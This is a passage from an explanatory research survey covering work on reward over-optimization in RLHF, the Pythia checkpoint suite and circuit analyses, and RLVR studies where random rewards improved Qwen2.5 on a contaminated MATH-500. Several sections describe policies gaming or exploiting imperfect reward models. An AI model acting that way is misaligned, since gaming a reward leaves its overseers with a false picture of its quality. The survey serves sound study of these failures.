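*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the gold-model design and used the two conservative ensemble rules as baselines, but replaced the data and all the models. Its reward model also learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. During reinforcement learning, the method gives the lowest possible value to any token that these data do not support, which discourages answers the reward model has no basis for judging.

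To support this approach, they measured how often the proxy and the gold model agreed on which of two answers was better. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only supported tokens and on 58.1% when they did not. In their experiments, the new method avoided overoptimization at all three proxy sizes, while most of the baselines, including the ensembles, did not.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept AlpacaFarm and Pythia but added a second dataset, a second model family and new gold models. In their training method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. An error in the reward model does the most damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. For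 each answer j, they calculate:

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Here A_j is the answer's score minus the group average, h_j is the reward model's internal representation of the answer (a list of numbers), and h̄ is the group's average h. Δ_j is the size of the smallest change to the scoring layer's weights that would move the answer's score to the other side of the group average. The method multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error to guard against. If ε is 0.5, an answer with a Δ of 2 keeps 75% of its effect, while an answer with a Δ of 0.25 gets a multiplier of −1, so training pushes it in the opposite direction.

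This method had the highest win rate in five of six comparisons, but the results for the older method, uncertainty-weighted ensembles, are more informative about the testbed. On AlpacaFarm, the ensembles beat ordinary reinforcement learning with both policies tested, by 38.3% to 26.9% and by 46.9% to 42.3%. They lost to it with all four policies on Reddit summaries. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the ensemble's win rate was 6.1%, compared with 15.7% for the policy before any reinforcement learning.

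Testing only on AlpacaFarm would have made the ensemble look better. The dataset doesn't fully explain the difference, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped on the same kind of Reddit summaries. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models in each ensemble to keep its total size comparable with that of a single proxy. Both of the AlpacaFarm results for ensembles come from single runs. Results for the method by Dai and colleagues also varied. It had the highest win rate with one policy on Reddit summaries but fell below the starting policy in both AlpacaFarm comparisons, which were also single runs.

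The table lists the main experiments in each study.

| Study | Dataset | Policy | Gold model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm | Pythia 1.4B | AlpacaFarm 7B | Do ensembles prevent overoptimization? |
| Ahmed and colleagues | AlpacaFarm | OPT 1.3B | OPT 6.7B | Can the members share one model? |
| Wolf and colleagues | AlpacaFarm | Pythia 410M | AlpacaFarm 7B | Does retraining on new labels help? |
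| Dai and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Alpaca 7B | Llama 3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback | Does penalizing unfamiliar tokens help? |
| Ono and colleagues | AlpacaFarm, Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B and 2.8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B | Skywork 8B or GPT-4.1 Nano | Does discounting fragile scores help? |

Overoptimization appeared in all five studies, so it is not specific to GPT-3 or Pythia. The evidence for the remedies is weaker. Each group reported that its own method worked, and in the one comparison across two datasets, the methods ranked differently on each.

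### Documented influence and guesswork

Ahmed and colleagues say they chose their dataset because "the most relevant prior work studying overoptimisation focused on this dataset," citing Coste and colleagues. They also justify using three ensemble members by saying that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth. This misreads Coste and colleagues, who reported a noticeable gap between three members and four, and little difference between four and five.

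Wolf and colleagues reused more of the materials. Their smaller proxies started from a Pythia checkpoint that Coste and colleagues had fine-tuned and released. They also kept the same gold model and some of the same training settings. They defended their small policy partly by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimization curve. But their policy was about a third the size of the smaller one in that test, so they were relying on the result well outside the tested range.

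Dai and colleagues chose the gold-model design because human evaluation was too expensive. They described the design as "widely accepted" but acknowledged that models judge more consistently than people do. By 2026 some researchers no longer saw a need to retest the basic findings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left reward hacking and ensembles out of their experiments, calling them "well-established phenomena" and citing Gao, Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues.

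These statements show that the testbed influenced how researchers ran their experiments. Its influence on the questions they asked is harder to establish. Later researchers kept asking how to stop a policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model, but Gao and colleagues had already made that question prominent. The question may also have persisted because some of the same people worked on more than one project. Robert Kirk co-wrote both the original ensemble study and the one on repeated retraining, and Xuechen Li helped create AlpacaFarm before working on the shared-model ensemble. They might have pursued the same questions with other materials.

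It is even harder to say which questions the testbed led researchers to neglect. AlpacaFarm's instructions are single requests, and Coste and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, so the testbed is poorly suited to studying a policy that exploits its reward over a long task. The gold model's preferences also never change, unlike people's. The shared materials may not be the only reason this group of studies lacks work on these topics. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their own reward models and still studied short outputs and fixed preferences, which suggests that cost and convenience matter whichever materials researchers use. Researchers could also study changing preferences with the existing testbed by repeating the experiment by Wolf and colleagues and switching to a different gold model between rounds.

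## Pythia and other model suites with training checkpoints

Coste and colleagues used Pythia models as ready-made policies and proxies, although Biderman and colleagues had built the suite to study how language models change during training and how those changes depend on model size. When a developer releases only the finished weights, others can test what a model can do, but not when it learned to do it or which data were responsible. Few developers had released much more than that. Pythia offers 154 checkpoints per model, while among the suites that Biderman and colleagues compared with it, GPT-Neo offered 30, BLOOM eight and OPT at least two.

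### What the suite contains

The original Pythia suite has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each of the 16 models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The deduplicated Pile contains 207 billion tokens, so training on it took about one and a half passes.

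At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of 1,024 passages, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Each passage has 2,048 tokens, so a batch has about 2.1 million, and a full run takes 143,000 steps. Biderman and colleagues saved every model at step 0, before any training, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and after that every 1,000 steps. Models trained on the same version of the Pile used the same batches in the same order. A released tool recovers the text of each batch, so researchers can find out exactly what a model had trained on by any checkpoint.

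Biderman and colleagues put consistency across model sizes ahead of quality. They gave every model the same arrangement of internal layers, although earlier work advised against it for models under 6 billion parameters, and used batches four to eight times larger than usual for models under 1 billion. They expected some of these choices to hurt the small models, but Pythia performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. They also designed the suite with interpretability research in mind. They used separate weights for taking in words and producing them, because earlier work suggested that this makes such research easier, and the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-70m* names interpretability as a main purpose of the suite.

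### Three experiments that used the training record

Biderman and colleagues demonstrated the suite with three experiments. In one, they tested how the frequency of gendered pronouns in the training data affects gender bias. They restarted models of four sizes from a checkpoint 7% before the end of training and repeated the rest of the run on the same batches, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. Almost nothing else differed between the original and repeated runs, so a change in bias was easier to attribute to the pronouns than it would have been with models trained on two different datasets.

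The intervention made the models' choices less stereotypical at every size on WinoBias, which tests how a model matches pronouns to occupations. The 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to going against them. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the bias or the test was unstable. They had also adapted both tests, which were designed for other kinds of language model.

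Another experiment tested whether models are more likely to memorize text that comes late in training. The researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If position makes no difference, memorized passages turn up at a constant rate, and the number k in a batch follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

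Here λ is the average number per batch. If late passages were easier to memorize, the counts would vary more than this formula predicts. The counts for the 12B model fit the formula very well, so a developer probably cannot prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training. Biderman and colleagues still recommended putting such text early, so that developers could notice memorization before training ended.

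The last experiment compared a model's accuracy on questions about a number or a fact with how often the relevant terms had appeared in its training data up to that checkpoint. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with frequency after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. The correlation was mostly absent in smaller models, but this is hard to interpret because models under 1 billion parameters got few answers right at any stage, so their accuracy had little room to vary with frequency. Unlike the pronoun experiment, this one did not change the training data, so it cannot show that higher frequency caused higher accuracy.

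### Following one task through training

Later researchers used the checkpoints to study how a model's internal mechanisms form. One of their standard tasks is indirect object identification. A model reads an unfinished sentence, for example "John and Mary were at the shop, and John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The usual measure is the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token:

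logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A difference of zero means the model assigns the two names equal probability. A difference of 1 makes Mary about 2.7 times as likely as John.

The task became popular because researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, performs it. They traced the behaviour to a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for most of it. The circuit's main parts are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

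Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for such circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied this task and three others, including subject–verb agreement. Each time, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when the connections outside it carried activity from a different sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

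The heads responsible for the indirect object task appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Name movers, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads later changed function. One head in the 160M model became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady. The models' overall method for the task stayed much the same throughout, and Tigges and colleagues concluded that studying a small, fully trained model can be informative about larger models and other stages of training.

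Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show precisely how similar the timing is. Each training step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the only checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Two heads that emerged nearly 2 billion tokens apart could appear to have emerged together.

The circuit also differs between model families. GPT-2 Small has copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that already appears in the text. They make GPT-2 worse at this task because they act on the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that similar heads in Pythia improve performance because they act mainly on the repeated name. A researcher who knew only one family would get the role of these heads wrong in the other.

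Tigges and colleagues used Pythia because, they said, it was the only suite with checkpoints for models of many sizes. They excluded OLMo, a suite from the Allen Institute for AI, because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. They also chose their tasks partly because even small models could manage them. By their own account, then, what was available influenced both which models they studied and which questions they asked. They acknowledged that their findings might hold only for Pythia and that results might differ on harder tasks.

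### A dip that the checkpoints barely capture

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models get worse at the indirect object task before they get better. It measured how often a model gives the correct name a higher score than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50%. The 160M model starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000 and ends close to 100%. The 410M model falls to 29.3% at the same step, and the 1B model to 36.3% at step 1,000. The 160M model's predictions of ordinary text keep improving during the dip, so anyone watching only the overall training loss would miss it.

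The dip is a change in the relative probability of two names, and few people reading the model's output would notice it. At the low point, the 160M model's most likely next token was neither name on 98.7% of the prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. Early in training, some attention heads copy the repeated name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads in the 160M model with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the logit difference improved by 0.80. The head that later counteracts the copying still has little effect at this stage. At step 2,000, it directs under 1% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the repeated name, compared with 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training.

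To test this explanation, they copied the weights of the fully trained suppression head into the model from step 2,000. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and accuracy rose to 68.7%. This one head therefore accounts for a good part of the recovery, but copying it closed only 35% of the gap to the final logit difference.

*Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier study of the dip, reported that a simple classifier could identify with 99% accuracy whether a name was a repeat from the 160M model's internal activity, even while the model did badly on the task. However, the same kind of classifier reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the 160M model had learned to detect repetition.

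The official checkpoints show that the dip exists but not exactly when it is deepest. For the 160M model, accuracy is lowest at the step 2,000 checkpoint, and the neighboring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin therefore trained another 160M model from scratch and saved it every 50 steps through this period. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

That figure comes from the new model and cannot be assumed to hold for the official one. The researchers used the deduplicated Pile and a different random seed, according to their model card, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (2026). The new model's loss on held-out text differed clearly from that of EleutherAI's deduplicated 160M model at step 1,000, but stayed close to it from step 2,000 onward. The copying heads also mattered less in the new model, where replacing their output improved the logit difference by only 0.18. The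 dense checkpoints show how quickly such a change can happen, but the exact low point of the official run remains unknown.

The dip appears across training runs and in a second model family. Dahiya and Blondin found it in nine other 160M Pythia runs, with lowest accuracies between 14.7% and 36.3%, and in an early checkpoint of OLMo-1B, where accuracy was 43.7%. Disrupting OLMo's internal activity at the second mention of the repeated name improved the early checkpoint's logit difference by 0.04, compared with 0.95 for Pythia 160M. At the end of training, the same intervention was very harmful in both models. OLMo therefore showed the same pattern, but its early effect was about 20 times smaller. Dahiya and Blondin limit their detailed account of copying and suppression to three Pythia sizes.

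### Ten runs instead of one

The nine extra 160M runs came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a later extension of the suite. The original Pythia has only one run for each combination of size and data, so a surprising result could be an accident of that run's starting weights or data order. *PolyPythias* added 45 runs, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten seeds per size.

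A new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists six more 160M runs that separate the two, three with only a new data order and three with only new starting weights. Researchers can therefore test which of the two causes a difference only at the 160M size.

Training was mostly stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the seeds of each model size on four benchmarks and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average. They found two, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Both had sudden jumps in training loss and sharp drops in accuracy.

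Two of the ten runs at the largest size tested went wrong, which is not entirely reassuring. The extension stops at 410 million parameters because of cost, so it does not measure how often runs go wrong at the five larger sizes. Many of the suite's more interesting results, including the one on term frequency, come from those sizes.

Similar accuracy also conceals a good deal of disagreement. van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds gave the same answers with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

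κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Agreement between seeds settled at a κ of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Researchers can reasonably use one seed to study average accuracy, but an explanation of why a model gives a particular answer may apply only to the seed studied.

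The repeated runs are also relevant to the question about bias tests that Biderman and colleagues left open. Scores on these tests varied widely between seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' actual biases differ less than their scores do.

They also did not find a way to spot a bad run early. They grouped checkpoints into five states using statistics of the models' weights. Stable runs passed through the states in order, whereas the two bad 410M runs returned to earlier ones. The time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in the 410M models' final accuracy, but this is a fit to only ten runs, two of which were far worse than the others. Predicting the outcome reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which point most of the training budget has been spent.

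### Versions, names and unequal models

Pythia's main appeal is that its models are designed to differ only in size. Those in the first release also differed in other ways, so EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to correct this, though some differences remain.

| Difference from the other models | Models affected | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million | 160M, 410M, 1.4B | Corrected in 2023 |
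| Learning rate that fell to zero instead of a tenth of its peak | 6.9B, 12B | Corrected in 2023 |
| Another 16-bit number format | 1B | Remains |
| Another method of setting the starting weights | 6.9B and reportedly 12B | Reported, apparently remains |

EleutherAI says in the model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped* that the retraining had no impact on benchmark performance. The older models are still available under names ending in "v0", but for the three with larger batches, the checkpoint labelled step 1,000 is really from step 500, according to a March 2025 copy of the project's README on the software index Ecosyste.ms. EleutherAI relabelled these checkpoints so that the same label always means the same number of tokens, which means that anyone who uses the labels to count weight updates will be wrong by a factor of two.

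EleutherAI also renamed the models in January 2023, when it began including the weights that represent individual words in its parameter counts. The model now called 70M used to be 19M, and 160M used to be 125M. At the same time, it replaced a model that a typo had made smaller than intended. For most analyses, Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without the word weights, which make up almost three quarters of the smallest original model. The 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has only 16, so depth does not rise steadily with size.

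The report about starting weights is less certain. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists an open issue about inconsistent initialization of the 6.9B model. An unofficial note on the suite, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, traces the problem to a missing setting and says that it also affects the 12B model. If so, it could matter for the findings on circuits. Tigges and colleagues were surprised that these same two models learned the indirect object task more slowly than models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They suggested that there may be a limit to how fast the necessary heads can form. The difference in starting weights could also help explain the slower learning, though the overlap may be a coincidence.

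Sources also disagree about which text the 14M and 31M models were trained on. The README from March 2025 labels both as "standard", meaning trained on the full Pile. The card for Pythia-14M-deduped says that the model was trained on the deduplicated Pile and that no other version of it exists. According to the unofficial note, the pages named pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026, when EleutherAI moved those models to new names and replaced them with standard ones.

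The official sources support only part of this account. The collection page for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* lists the deduplicated 14M model next to seeds 1 to 9, where the original run belongs, which fits the reported move. But according to the card, there is no standard version, which conflicts with the claim that one is now on the old page. The original 14M model was probably trained on deduplicated text. For the 31M model, the evidence is mainly the note.

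If the note is right, every comparison between seeds at 14M and 31M would mix a change of seed with a change of data, because van der Wal and colleagues calculated agreement by comparing each seed with the original run, and they trained their new seeds on the standard Pile. The three larger sizes are unaffected. The effect on average accuracy is probably small, since Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication, but the effect on individual answers is unknown.

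Correcting a model's page does not change the copies people have already downloaded. A stored version of the page for EleutherAI's *pythia-14m* has no model card identifying the training data, and it lists 89,591 downloads in a month. The page for *pythia-31m* also had no card and listed 71,062. Documentation for Unity, a computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts, lists a shared copy of *pythia-14m* downloaded in April 2025. Unless they know about the reported change, users of that copy would not realize that it might differ from a newer download with the same name.

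### Who shaped the suite, and who uses it

According to the README, EleutherAI trained the 14M and 31M models at the request of alignment researchers who wanted to study how sparse autoencoders scale. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. Training one takes less compute on a smaller model. A user had also opened an issue about repeated runs with different seeds well before van der Wal and colleagues published theirs, although there is no evidence that this request led to the extension.

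In this case an existing research agenda changed the artifact, while people usually worry about the reverse. The new models then made the same kind of work easier for everyone else. Stella Biderman co-wrote the original Pythia paper, the study of circuits by Tigges and colleagues, and the study of repeated runs, so Pythia's developers did part of the research on it themselves, following their own plans.

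Download counts suggest very wide use of Pythia, though they are a poor guide to the number of researchers because automated tests can download a small model thousands of times. A mirror of EleutherAI's page on Hugging Face, which hosts the models, lists 3.22 million downloads for the 160M model and 674,000 for the 70M. The card for the first of the new 160M seeds lists about 22,000 in a month. If the larger figures also cover a month, the original 160M run gets nearly 150 times as many downloads as the new seed. This gap suggests that few users check their results on a second seed, even though doing so requires no training.

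Researchers also reuse Pythia's architecture without its weights. Askari, Sieker and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Pythia 160M architecture from scratch on 12.5 million tokens of non-conversational text to study how language models become sensitive to conversational norms. Such work does not depend on the peculiarities of EleutherAI's training runs.

### Base models and assistants

Pythia models are base models, trained only to predict text. EleutherAI warns that they will not respond to prompts as ChatGPT does, because nobody has trained them to follow instructions or fine-tuned them with human feedback. The checkpoints therefore do not show how a model learns to refuse a request, flatter a user or exploit a reward model. The models are also small and struggle with two-digit multiplication, so they are of little use for studying long reasoning or careful deception.

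Researchers can add the missing training themselves, as Coste and colleagues did. But each group then trains its own assistant with its own recipe, so they lose the advantage of a shared, fully documented history once feedback training starts.

Several later projects have released their own training records, including LLM360's Amber and K2-65B, Zyphra's BlackMamba and AI2's OLMo, all of which EleutherAI's README lists as inspired by Pythia. OLMo is the most useful of these for studying assistants because AI2 has also released records of its post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. For OLMo 2, AI2 released separate models after ordinary fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, along with the data. A researcher who finds an unwanted behavior in the final assistant can check which stage introduced it, then look for the training examples that caused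 it.

OLMo's post-training is still one developer's recipe, and it relies on other shared artifacts. In 2024, AI2 used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback for the preference training of its first OLMo assistant. GPT-4 generated the preference labels in that dataset, so comparing this assistant with its base model shows the effect of training on AI labels, which may differ from the effect of training on human labels.

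## When reinforcement learning results depended on one model family

Researchers choose Pythia because they can look up how its models were trained. Many open studies of mathematical reasoning in 2025 instead used Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which released the weights but not the training data. Some of these studies found that models could improve with almost no reliable feedback. Later work showed that this finding often did not hold for other models or tests.

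### Why so many studies used Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model of RLHF with a program that checks each answer. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write a group of answers to each problem. An answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then calculates its advantage:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

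Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, became a standard test. Qwen2.5 was a natural choice of model because it was freely available and good at mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) called Qwen models the "de facto choice" for open research on RLVR and listed ten recent papers centred on one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

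Even critics kept parts of this setup. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused on Qwen2.5 in *Reasoning or Memorization?* because earlier research had done so, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same reason for using MATH-500 in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. These choices were reasonable, since critics have to reproduce a result before they can explain it, but they also show how earlier studies influenced later ones.

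### Training on coin tosses

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and kept the other settings the same. The model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training. The table shows the improvement in percentage points.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
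| Incorrect | it matches a majority-vote answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in a box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. OLMo 2 models and Meta's Llama 3 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards.

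Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods on ten models. One method uses majority votes on unlabelled test problems, and the other uses a single labelled problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others. This is direct evidence that the choice of model affected conclusions in the literature.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

One explanation is that random rewards strengthen behaviors a model already has. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 problems contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote a program and predicted the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%.

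Shao and colleagues then made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 64.4%. It lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never written code on these problems, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, so something else has to favour the model's existing behaviour. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move a probability in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, random rewards can push it down but not further up. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, they can push it up but not further down. Clipping therefore tends to pull probabilities back towards their earlier values.

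Tokens with a high probability are an exception. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token at 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never pulls this token down after a rise, though it can still pull it up after a fall. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets no such advantage.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably increased accuracy or the use of code, although some runs improved by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but they made clipping the main explanation in a February 2026 revision.

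Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. The experiment is better evidence than the calculation, which compares only the sizes of the two effects. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal averages out to zero, but a small bias from clipping can accumulate if its direction stays constant.

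### Contamination

Qwen may also have seen the test problems and their solutions during its original training. To check, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problems word for word.

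This is strong evidence that Qwen had trained on MATH-500 problems, but it doesn't prove that memorization caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

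The new problems were also a different kind of task from those in MATH-500. They were long arithmetic expressions whose answers often had many decimals, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. The change of task could explain some of the difference in results. But Shao and colleagues had seen something similar on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

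Memorized answers don't fully explain Qwen's behavior on familiar problems. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, but stopped writing code when they changed the story around the numbers. The model may have learned a method for familiar kinds of problems as well as some of the answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside a Qwen model that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They copied its internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and identified layers 18 to 20 as where the model retrieves memorized answers. Llama showed no comparable pattern. They could raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. However, they had treated a problem as memorized if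 the model's answer went from wrong to right during training, which partly assumes what they wanted to show.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards are less harmful to a model that already gets most answers right. In a group of G answers, n of which are correct, random rewards take away some of the above-average reward that correct answers would otherwise receive. The expected loss is:

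n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. A smaller loss also does not amount to a gain. Chen and colleagues add that, for strong models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. Even so, their argument is a better explanation of why strong models train more steadily than of why they improve.

Their experiments show that gains can occur outside Qwen. They used a Llama model trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not make similar gains.

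These results suggest that contamination alone isn't a sufficient explanation, but they don't rule it out for the Llama model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. They also report gains for QwQ-32B, which they treat as a separate family even though it comes from the Qwen team.

### The dispute in late 2026

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2's saved checkpoints to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it learns from. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after training had moved to a more selective data mixture. Both then trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

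The training material had the same number of correct answers for both checkpoints, so that number cannot explain this difference. Memorized test answers are an unlikely explanation because the problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint had abilities it was not yet using, and that even random training could bring them out.

Individual runs varied widely, though. The later checkpoint, using answers written by the earlier one, rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average, so a single run could have supported very different conclusions. The study also complicates the contrast between Qwen and other families, because OLMo 2 had shown little benefit in the original experiments. The stage of training and the task evidently matter as well.

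Some of the original gain may reflect a poor starting measurement. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without that format. A follow-up post by the original team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more broadly that papers on reinforcement learning often compare their trained models with baselines that understate the original model's ability.

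Scoring programs can also create false gains. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four 7B models that other researchers had trained on mathematics using RLVR, each against the model it had started from. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, common scoring programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that recognized answers both in a box and in ordinary text, the gain fell to 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from changes in answer format.

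This does not explain the gains on MATH-500, where the original models already boxed nearly all their answers and Lyu found almost no false gain when the grading program read the boxed answer. Lyu also studied models trained with correct rewards, not random ones. The result mainly weakens claims that training on mathematics improves reasoning in other subjects. The result may not hold for larger models, since almost none of the gain in one 32B model came from format.

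In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in RLVR rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the cause of the gains an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also partly compatible. Training could amplify both memorized solutions and a habit of writing code, and Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorized answers. The evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of how random rewards work.

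### What a second model can and cannot show

A study that trains only Qwen2.5 and tests it only on MATH-500 cannot separate the effect of a reward from the effect of pairing that model with that test. Many such studies can reach the same result because they share the model and the test. Shao and colleagues exposed the problem by changing the model, and Wu and colleagues by changing the test.

Correct rewards also improved OLMo 2, so neither result shows that RLVR fails in general. A failure on Llama doesn't prove that a reward is useless, because Llama may lack an ability that the reward would bring out in a stronger model. Testing a second family is less informative if that family was trained on the same test problems.

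Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, using benchmarks newer than the models, checking for contamination, and training with random and format rewards for comparison. This standard is demanding but useful. For example, a new reward that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points has done no better than a random reward did.

### Faulty rewards in alignment research

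Alignment researchers study faulty rewards to learn what happens when the people or programs supervising a model make mistakes. If a model improves under almost any reward, such a study can make poor supervision look adequate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 when trained without reward errors and 72.0% when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

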